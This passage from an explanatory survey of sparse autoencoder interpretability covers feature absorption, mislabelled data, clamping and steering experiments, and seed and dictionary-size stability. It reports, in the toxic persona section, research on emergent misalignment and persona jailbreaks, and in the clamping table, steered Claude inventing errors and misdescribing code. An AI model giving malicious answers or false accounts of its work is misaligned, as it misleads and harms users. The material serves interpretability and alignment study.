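The two successful measures don't always agree. For one SAE design on the bird images, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues interpret this as a loss of interpretability in larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries may instead have narrower features, which fit the original photographs but don't respond to the unusual birds that editing produces.

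### How a narrower feature takes over

*A is for Absorption*, the most thorough study of missed cases, used a concept that can be labelled unambiguously, the first letter of a word. It tested Gemma 2 2B with prompts that gave examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked about a new word. It also trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE feature closest to that probe.

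In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, a feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A narrower feature for variants of "short" fired instead, an effect called absorption.

The direction of the narrower feature, the one for "short", had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the narrower feature was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other S-words, so it contributed about as much to the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, so the information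 about the first letter had moved into the feature for "short".

The main feature's strongest examples don't reveal this, because they all start with S. Random inactive examples are unlikely to reveal it either. If a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens and the feature misses a third of the cases, a sample of 100 inactive tokens has about a 3% chance of including a miss.

The misses matter more for a detector than the overall figure suggests, because they aren't spread evenly. A detector that missed a random third of cases would probably still catch a behaviour that occurred repeatedly, but one with an absorbed exception could miss the same kind of case every time.

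Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment with artificial data, a general feature had a value of 1.00 when its concept occurred alone. When a narrower concept was also present, the value fell to 0.22, although the general concept was just as strong. Reducing the general concept's strength to 0.75 switched the feature off. Some weak activations may therefore correctly detect a concept that is strongly present, and discarding them to improve specificity would reduce sensitivity.

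Letting the probe use more features sometimes helps. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with "l" and "L", so a probe with two features did much better than one with a single feature. This is feature splitting, and both features are easy to identify. Absorption is harder to fix because each missing word may need its own feature.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place.

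### When no feature matches

A missing match can be the fault of the labels. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, CoLA, marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The best feature had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent false alarms were on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset marks as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. On sentences where the verdict and the label differed, the feature agreed with the verdict more often than an ordinary probe trained on the labels did. A single feature has less room to learn a dataset's mistakes. (The ordinary probe also helped to find mislabelled sentences, so this use doesn't require an SAE.)

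Simon and Zou found a similar case in Swiss-Prot. A feature that fires on a pattern called a Nudix box was highly active on one protein that lacked the Nudix box label, and another database confirmed that the protein contains the pattern.

Sometimes the labels are accurate but use different categories from the network's. Linear probes can recover a chess position as "my pieces" and "your pieces" but not as "white" and "black". One of Karvonen and colleagues' features fires for a knight on e2 or e7, which are mirror-image squares. It may represent an opponent's knight one row from the opponent's own back rank. Someone comparing it only with the label "white knight on e2" would consider it a poor match, although it may be a good feature.

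Human categories can also be finer than the network's. The features that Klotz and colleagues matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts too, so they seem to represent the colour without its location. For "purple underparts", none of the four images with the strongest activations showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues explain this by its rarity in the data.

When an SAE has no feature that matches a concept, a linear probe can help show whether the cause is the SAE or the network. If the probe also does poorly, as with forks in chess, the network may not represent the concept as a direction, in which case the SAE shouldn't be expected to find it. If the probe succeeds where the features fail, the information is available but the SAE has divided it up differently. That doesn't prove that the SAE is wrong, because a probe trained on human labels can find a direction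 that the network never uses. The first-letter experiment is stronger evidence against the SAE, because it suggests that the model does use the "starts with S" direction. Removing the feature for "short" significantly affected the model's preference for S only while the feature still contained a component in that direction.

Many features also have no matching label. In ESM-2, fewer than 20% of the features across layers match a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, using example proteins and their database entries, and then predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72, and the correlation depended very little on how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One feature without a matching annotation responds to a particular kind of helix that occurs in proteins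 with quite different functions.

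## Changing a feature and watching the output

Formulas, ratings and labelled data test when a feature is active. A feature could pass all these tests and still have no effect on what the network does. So researchers also change the feature while the network runs and see whether the output changes in a way that fits the label.

Standard SAE training never uses the network's output. If changing a feature affects the output in a way that fits the feature's name, that effect is therefore new evidence for the name, as long as the researchers chose the name by looking only at the inputs that activate the feature.

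### Output weights, ablation and clamping

Bricken and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on the Arabic feature in their one-layer network.

The first needs no text. Between the layer that the SAE studies and the output, the network does little more than multiply by fixed weights. Multiplying the feature's direction by the same weights gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, called its output weight or logit weight. Only the differences between these numbers matter, so the team shifted them to make the median zero. A token with a positive weight becomes more likely when the feature is active. If a token has a weight of 0.5 and the feature has a value of 6, the token's logit rises by 3, which multiplies its odds against a token with zero weight by about 20.

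For the Arabic feature, most of the weights are close to zero, but a small, separate group has large positive values. These weights seem to belong to Arabic characters and the tokens that make up parts of them.

Output weights could overstate a feature's importance for three reasons. The weights might be too small to matter at the values the feature usually takes. The feature might be active only where other features make Arabic tokens extremely unlikely. The calculation of the weights might also be inaccurate, because it approximates a step in which the network rescales its activations.

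Ablation avoids these problems by using real text and the whole network:

1. Run a passage through the network up to the layer that the SAE studies.
2. Use the encoder to find the feature's value on each token.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, its value times its direction, from each activation.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare the probability of each actual next token with its probability in a normal run.

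Without the feature, the network became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The effect was larger where the feature had been more active. The only tokens the network predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. In a deep network, later layers can partly compensate for the removal of a feature, but this network has no later layers.

The third test is clamping, which, unlike ablation, tests what a feature does where it would normally be inactive. Bricken and colleagues gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally continue in an obvious way. They then held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value and sampled new continuations, which they present as further support for the Arabic label.

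### Clamping features in Claude

Clamping takes more care in a large model, because an SAE's reconstruction is incomplete. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE had failed to capture, which was up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the usual solution, which is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit. If feature i has the value fᵢ(x) and α is the value chosen for it, the result simplifies to

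x_new = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

The rest of the activation stays the same. If the feature was inactive, clamping adds α times its direction, so the outcome doesn't depend on when the feature would normally fire. Clamping can therefore reveal faults that don't show up in automated scores. In Chanin's SAE with shuffled directions, for example, clamping a feature would have produced a different feature's effect.

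In 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped several of the features they had named in Claude 3 Sonnet, setting each to a multiple of its highest observed activation.

| Feature | Clamped to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Claude identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Claude mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 3× | Claude invents an error message for a correct program |
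| Code error | −5× | Claude ignores a bug and gives the result of the corrected program |
| Addition | 5× | Claude says that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |

The team labeled the bridge and transit features based only on what activates them, then clamped the features on prompts where they were inactive.

In the addition experiment, Claude gave the wrong number and said that the function adds its inputs, although the code multiplies them. A feature that merely disrupted arithmetic would be unlikely to produce that explanation.

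The code-error results are less conclusive. The invented message claims that Python can't add two whole numbers, which is false, so Claude wasn't responding to a real error. But both results in the table would also occur if the feature only tracked whether an error message was about to appear. A further experiment counts against this explanation. The team added a fresh input line to the end of the prompt, where no error message was due, and again clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. Claude then rewrote the function without the misspelling. However, Templeton and colleagues describe this behaviour as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

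### Values that never occur naturally

The experiments put the network in states that it doesn't normally enter. Ordinary text is very unlikely to push the bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum, and no text could push the code-error feature to −5 times its maximum, because ReLU prevents negative values.

These experiments show that later layers respond to the features' directions in a way that fits their labels. Very few directions would make a model claim to be a particular bridge, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But the results don't show that a feature has the same effect at its usual strength. The later layers aren't linear, so the effect of a large change may not be a scaled-up version of the effect of a small one.

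Clamping a feature to a high value also affects every direction that overlaps with it. If the bridge and Alcatraz features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, as assumed earlier, and the same natural maximum, clamping the bridge feature to ten times that maximum would add about three times as much of the Alcatraz feature as any real text would produce. Some of the effect on the output could therefore come from other San Francisco features.

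Someone who changes a feature at several strengths and shows only the most striking result has had several chances to find a match. Testing random directions of the same length, and choosing among strengths in the same way, would show how often this selection produces an apparent match by chance.

Ablation is better evidence of what a feature normally does, because it starts from a value the feature took on its own. There is ablation evidence for the Arabic feature. There is similar evidence for Claude's addition feature, which was among the ten features that contributed most to the answer when the model worked out the result of an addition function. Claude's identifying itself as the bridge is more memorable, but it is weaker evidence of normal use.

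### Swapping Texas for California

Changing one step in a chain of reasoning can be more informative than changing the subject. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the neurons in a model's MLP layers with features, in this case 30 million across all layers.

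The researchers traced which features influenced the answer and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The connections suggested that the model identifies the state and then its capital, and also has a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers fixed the labels and groups before running any interventions.

They then suppressed one group at a time by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

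For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A feature that only made the word "California" more likely would not have this effect. Something in the model has to combine the new state with the request for a capital, so the result suggests that the rest of the model uses these features as a representation of the state. But the California features came from a prompt whose answer was also Sacramento, so they might carry information about that answer. Putting the same features into a question about, say, a state's governor would help rule this out.

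The researchers changed whole groups of features, so the experiment doesn't show that any single feature represents California. In some cases, replacing Texas with something other than a US state required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these replacements may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Another of their experiments shows that where in the text a feature is changed can matter. When the model was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which changed the probability of the final word only when they did this at the line break, not at other tokens. If the intervention simply made a word more likely wherever it was applied, the location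 wouldn't matter so much. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of their interventions provide very little evidence, because their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects on features before that layer will match the traced connections. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers. They also got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

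### The toxic persona feature

In these examples, the researchers labelled features before changing them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI worked in the opposite order in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

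They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training. Their search had several stages:

1. Run GPT-4o and versions trained on incorrect answers on 44 test questions, and rank the features by how much more active they are in the retrained models.
2. Take 1,000 features with large increases and add each one's direction to GPT-4o's activations at a fixed strength.
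3. For the features that cause the most misaligned answers, adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.
4. Keep the ten strongest and look at the text that activates them.

The most effective feature was number 10 in the ranking. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The documents that activate it most strongly usually contain toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

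The steering result isn't independent evidence that the feature is linked to misalignment, because the researchers selected the feature for that effect. The documents are more independent evidence, since they come from ordinary text and chat logs and had no role in the selection. The feature's behaviour in unsteered models is also more independent. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the kinds of training data tested. Its activity also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

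Causing misalignment is not enough to show that a feature is about misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire, one covers first-person writing, and another has the label "misc. fiction/narration". All ten can make GPT-4o misaligned, so the researchers could not have chosen the labels from that effect alone.

More detailed tests distinguish the features better. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No retrained model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature. The toxic persona feature therefore seems to be one important part of the change in these models, but not all of it.

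### Detecting a concept and producing it

The bridge and the toxic persona are selected examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering more broadly, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from automatically written feature labels on Neuronpedia. For each concept, they added the feature's direction while asking the model to follow ordinary instructions.

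A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats the word "bridge" fails. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose how strongly to change the feature and measured the score on the other half.

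They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in text. In this table, "difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
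| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a way of retraining a model with little compute. The better results from LoRA and prompting matter to anyone who wants to control a model, but they have little bearing on whether features match concepts, since neither method has to find a direction.

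The bottom three rows are more relevant. Choosing features with labelled examples instead of automatic labels greatly improved detection, so many of the labels must have been poor. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the SAE's results. But the features chosen with labelled examples were no better at steering. The gap was even clearer for the linear probe, which was almost the best in the table at detection and the worst at steering. A low steering score is therefore weak evidence that a direction has nothing to do with a concept.

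In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain the split by distinguishing input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes, according to its output weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how likely the model then is to produce a token from the list.

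One feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. At moderate strength, it didn't steer the model toward its concept. At high strength, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

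The "primary" feature would do badly on a benchmark that checks whether the concept appears in the answer. But its effect fits its label, because "school" is a reasonable continuation of "primary". The effect to expect from a feature depends on whether it represents text the model has just processed or text it is about to produce. The Arabic feature represents both, which is natural because Arabic text usually continues in Arabic.

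Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma 2 models. Most scored high on either the input score or the output score and near zero on the other. Input features were common in the first half of each model and output features in the last third, while features in the middle tended to score low on both. The scores are based only on the particular tokens that a feature promotes, so a low score doesn't rule out a more abstract role.

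They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model, leaving out features with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeated with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA score reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The filtered scores are about three times those in AxBench, but much of the gain, especially in layer 31, comes from repeating the test with different instructions and possibly a judge that scored differently. The comparison with LoRA is also biased towards the SAE, because the filter removes concepts whose features steer badly, while LoRA's average includes every concept. Even so, the filter nearly doubled the score in layer 20, which is good evidence that some features steer better than others.

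Better labels also help. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a filter based on the output score. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Features chosen by their inputs alone were also surprisingly good at producing their labelled concepts. The best-matched features may both detect and produce a concept more often than the random sample suggests.

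However, successful steering doesn't show that a particular feature is the right one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well. If several similar features have the same effect, the test is stronger evidence for their general direction than for any one of them.

### Effects through an unused pathway

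A direction might even change the output as expected without being one that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a network into another. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they changed the projection onto v from its current value p to its value p′ in the other run:

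new activation = old activation + (p′ − p)v

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, the units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is the third value plus twice the second.

- The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output.
- The second unit is always zero, though it would affect the output if it weren't.
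- The third unit carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1). The other run has an input of 5. Patching in the third unit's value from that run gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The projection onto this direction is 0.71 in one run and 3.54 in the other. Adding the difference of 2.83 times the direction changes the units to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although the first unit can't affect the output and the second never carries any information. It works because the patch transfers the difference between the inputs from the first unit to the second, which activates a normally inactive pathway.

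Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first by searching for one that, when patched, would make "John" more likely than "Mary". They measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

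| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

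### What remains of the objection

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that description, pointing out that the toy network's third unit, the supposedly genuine one, fails the same test. The output depends only on twice the second unit plus the third. Removing the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect this sum leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remaining direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

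The direction that the activations lie along, (0.71, 0, 0.71), does even worse, keeping 10% of its effect by the same calculation, although an SAE trained on this network would be right to find it. Failing the test therefore does not prove that a direction is spurious. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction between the units in their toy network is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction take the role of the genuine one.

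Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and argue that the percentage reduction in preference can be misleading. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it probably would not have generalised to other pairs.

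The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results, with a useful direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP layer. They also expect the geometry behind the toy example to be common, but see it as an ordinary property of distributed representations. Their reply undermines the proposed test and the word "illusion", but the fact that a direction changes the output still doesn't show that the network normally uses it.

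SAE features are less exposed to the problem than the directions in these experiments. Makelov and colleagues found their directions by searching for an effect on the output, and such a search can combine unrelated parts into a direction that has the effect. An SAE's directions are fixed before anyone measures their effect on the output. Choosing the best of 1,000 features by their steering effect, as Wang and colleagues did, reintroduces some of the risk, but far less than searching over every possible direction.

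Clamping can mislead more easily than patching in one respect, because it can push along any direction, while patching needs a direction whose projection differs between two real inputs. Adding 2 to the second unit of the toy network raises the output by 4, although that unit is zero for every input. Steering is weak evidence about a feature's normal role unless the feature varies with the concept on real text and removing it at its natural strength affects the output. The Arabic feature meets both conditions. There is strong evidence that the bridge feature meets the first, but its famous demonstration doesn't test the second.

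## Repeated training runs and artificial data with known features

An SAE starts its training from random numbers. If a different random start gives a different dictionary, the features depend partly on chance. Researchers have checked this by repeating the training and comparing the dictionaries. They have also built artificial activations from known features, so that they can count how many an SAE recovers.

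### The same features in two networks

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer network with the same design, on the same text, but from a different random start, and then trained an SAE on it. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose values on the same text correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two networks' neurons in the same way. Part of that gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512.

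The values of the two Arabic features have a correlation of 0.91, but their output weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features promote tokens in Arabic script, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens differ, and these differences look like noise. In the most extreme case, two features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as @pone.0082392. Their values have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights are negatively correlated. The only token that both strongly promote is the full stop that comes next. When the researchers counted only the effect on the token that followed, features that fired together usually predicted the same things.

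A feature that appears in two networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. This doesn't prove that either network uses the feature as a unit, because both learned from the same text and could share a feature that only reflected that text. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledged that the SAE method might consistently create features of its own.

### One network, different random starts

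Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They still found a lot of disagreement between the features the two SAEs learned.

The researchers paired the features in the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the features' directions and once with the encoder's weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this test, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features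 had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Shared features got better automated scores on average, but many unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for detection. The feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was about 0.10.

A feature that doesn't reappear in another training run may still be real. If the network has many more real features than the dictionary can hold, two runs could each find a different subset of them.

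Agreement between training runs also depends on the SAE's design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Among their TopK SAEs, agreement fell with larger dictionaries or more active features and rose with longer training.

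### Matching by activity and by direction

Bricken and colleagues compared when features fire, because directions in two separately trained networks have no common set of axes. Paulo and Belrose could compare the directions themselves because they used a single network, but the two methods can give different results.

In the earlier example of absorption, a network had perpendicular directions for Arabic script and the prefix "al-". One SAE's "al-" feature might point along the "al-" direction, and another's halfway between the two directions. If both features fire on every "al-" and nowhere else, they match perfectly by activity. But the cosine similarity of their directions is only 0.71, barely above the threshold, and they would count as different features if the second pointed slightly more toward the Arabic script direction.

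Two encoders could also share a dictionary but activate different features for the same input, because different sets of active features can give the same point, as in the two-number example. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs.

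For closely matched features, similarity of direction and similarity of activity mostly agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two dictionaries for GPT-2. Among pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activity was.

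The median of 0.72 and the share of 42% therefore measure different things. The median is a typical correlation between small dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, while 42% is the share of features above a cutoff in TopK dictionaries eight times as large.

### What changes from run to run

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

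The stable features contribute most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. They fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and predictions far less. The unstable features also tend to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features.

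Few of the unstable features reappear individually from run to run, but together they occupy much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in every run. For example, if activations can fall anywhere in a plane, one SAE might describe them with directions pointing north and east, and another with directions pointing north-east and south-east. Both pairs of directions span the same plane, even though they have no direction in common.

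Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the SAEs found these almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 lay in one plane, and their counterparts in the SAEs reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

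More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. With about the same number of active features, an SAE trained with the older sparsity penalty had 0.3% unstable features and 81% stable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the SAE method creates recurring features from any input. When they trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

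### Dictionaries of different sizes

The researchers' choice of dictionary size changes the features more predictably than the random start does. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Similarly, one base64 feature became three in the one-layer network. Some concepts appear only when the dictionary grows. For example, the two larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries have a group of earthquake features, but the smallest has nothing similar nearby.

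*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* informally tests how many features persist between dictionaries of different sizes. The critic searched the features published for the largest dictionary for counterparts to the 22 additional safety-related features published for the smallest. Seven had counterparts, including features for biological weapons and for planning terrorist attacks, while the 15 that didn't included features for phishing and political revolution. The critic concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features.

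The tally can't support a conclusion that strong. A commenter pointed out that the published lists may be incomplete, and was 80% confident that a search of the whole dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. The matches also depend on interpreting short descriptions. One match pairs "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with descriptions of people deceiving others, which another reader might not accept.

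Leask and colleagues measured the effect of dictionary size directly by adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checking how the reconstruction error changed. The error should fall if the feature supplies missing information and rise if it duplicates information already there, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice.

In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, features from the larger dictionary tended to reduce the smaller one's error when added to it if their best match there had a similarity below 0.7. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest matches have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. The smaller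 dictionary therefore leaves out some of what the larger one captures, as well as summarizing it more coarsely.

### Taking the Einstein feature apart

A larger dictionary can also combine concepts that a smaller one keeps separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-feature dictionary could have one feature for each colour and one for each shape. A nine-feature dictionary could instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

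The sparsity penalty favours a single feature that combines colour and shape, even if the network always treats the two separately. As with absorption, one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones.

To see whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. Its input was the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, and it rebuilt each of them from about four of 2,304 more general parts. The parts of the feature for Albert Einstein responded to:

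- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The parts explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. This is well above chance, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. Some of the remaining 45% could be specific to Einstein, so the feature may combine general parts with something of its own.

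The parts may not be the network's basic units either. The second SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so it could join or split concepts for the same reasons as the first. Its parts closely resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that both reflect a particular level of detail.

### Can several descriptions be right?

Several dictionaries can describe the same activations accurately. For example, one can represent a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square", while another uses a single "blue square" feature. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

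This does little to weaken the more modest claims about features. A feature that fires almost only on Einstein still does so after someone has decomposed its direction. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the network uses the feature as a unit, because two descriptions with different units can reconstruct the activations equally well. Deciding between them requires other evidence.

Interventions could provide evidence about whether the network uses color and shape separately or in combination. If later layers respond to "blue" in the same way whatever the shape, changing the "blue" direction should have the same effect on squares and circles. Six separate color and shape features would then describe the network better than nine combined ones. If the network has a special response to blue squares, the description would need at least one combined feature.

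Combined features are also a problem for Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, because enlarging the dictionary can make it match the network's own units less closely. An ideal set may still exist, but combined features suggest that a larger dictionary alone won't be enough to find it.

### 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions

With artificial data, researchers choose the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. They made each artificial activation by picking an average of about 20 features, giving each a random strength and adding them up. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right average number active, which nobody knows for a real network.

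In one version, all the features were equally frequent. In the other, they ranged from very common to very rare, as features in language models seem to.

| SAE type | True features recovered, equal frequencies | True features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

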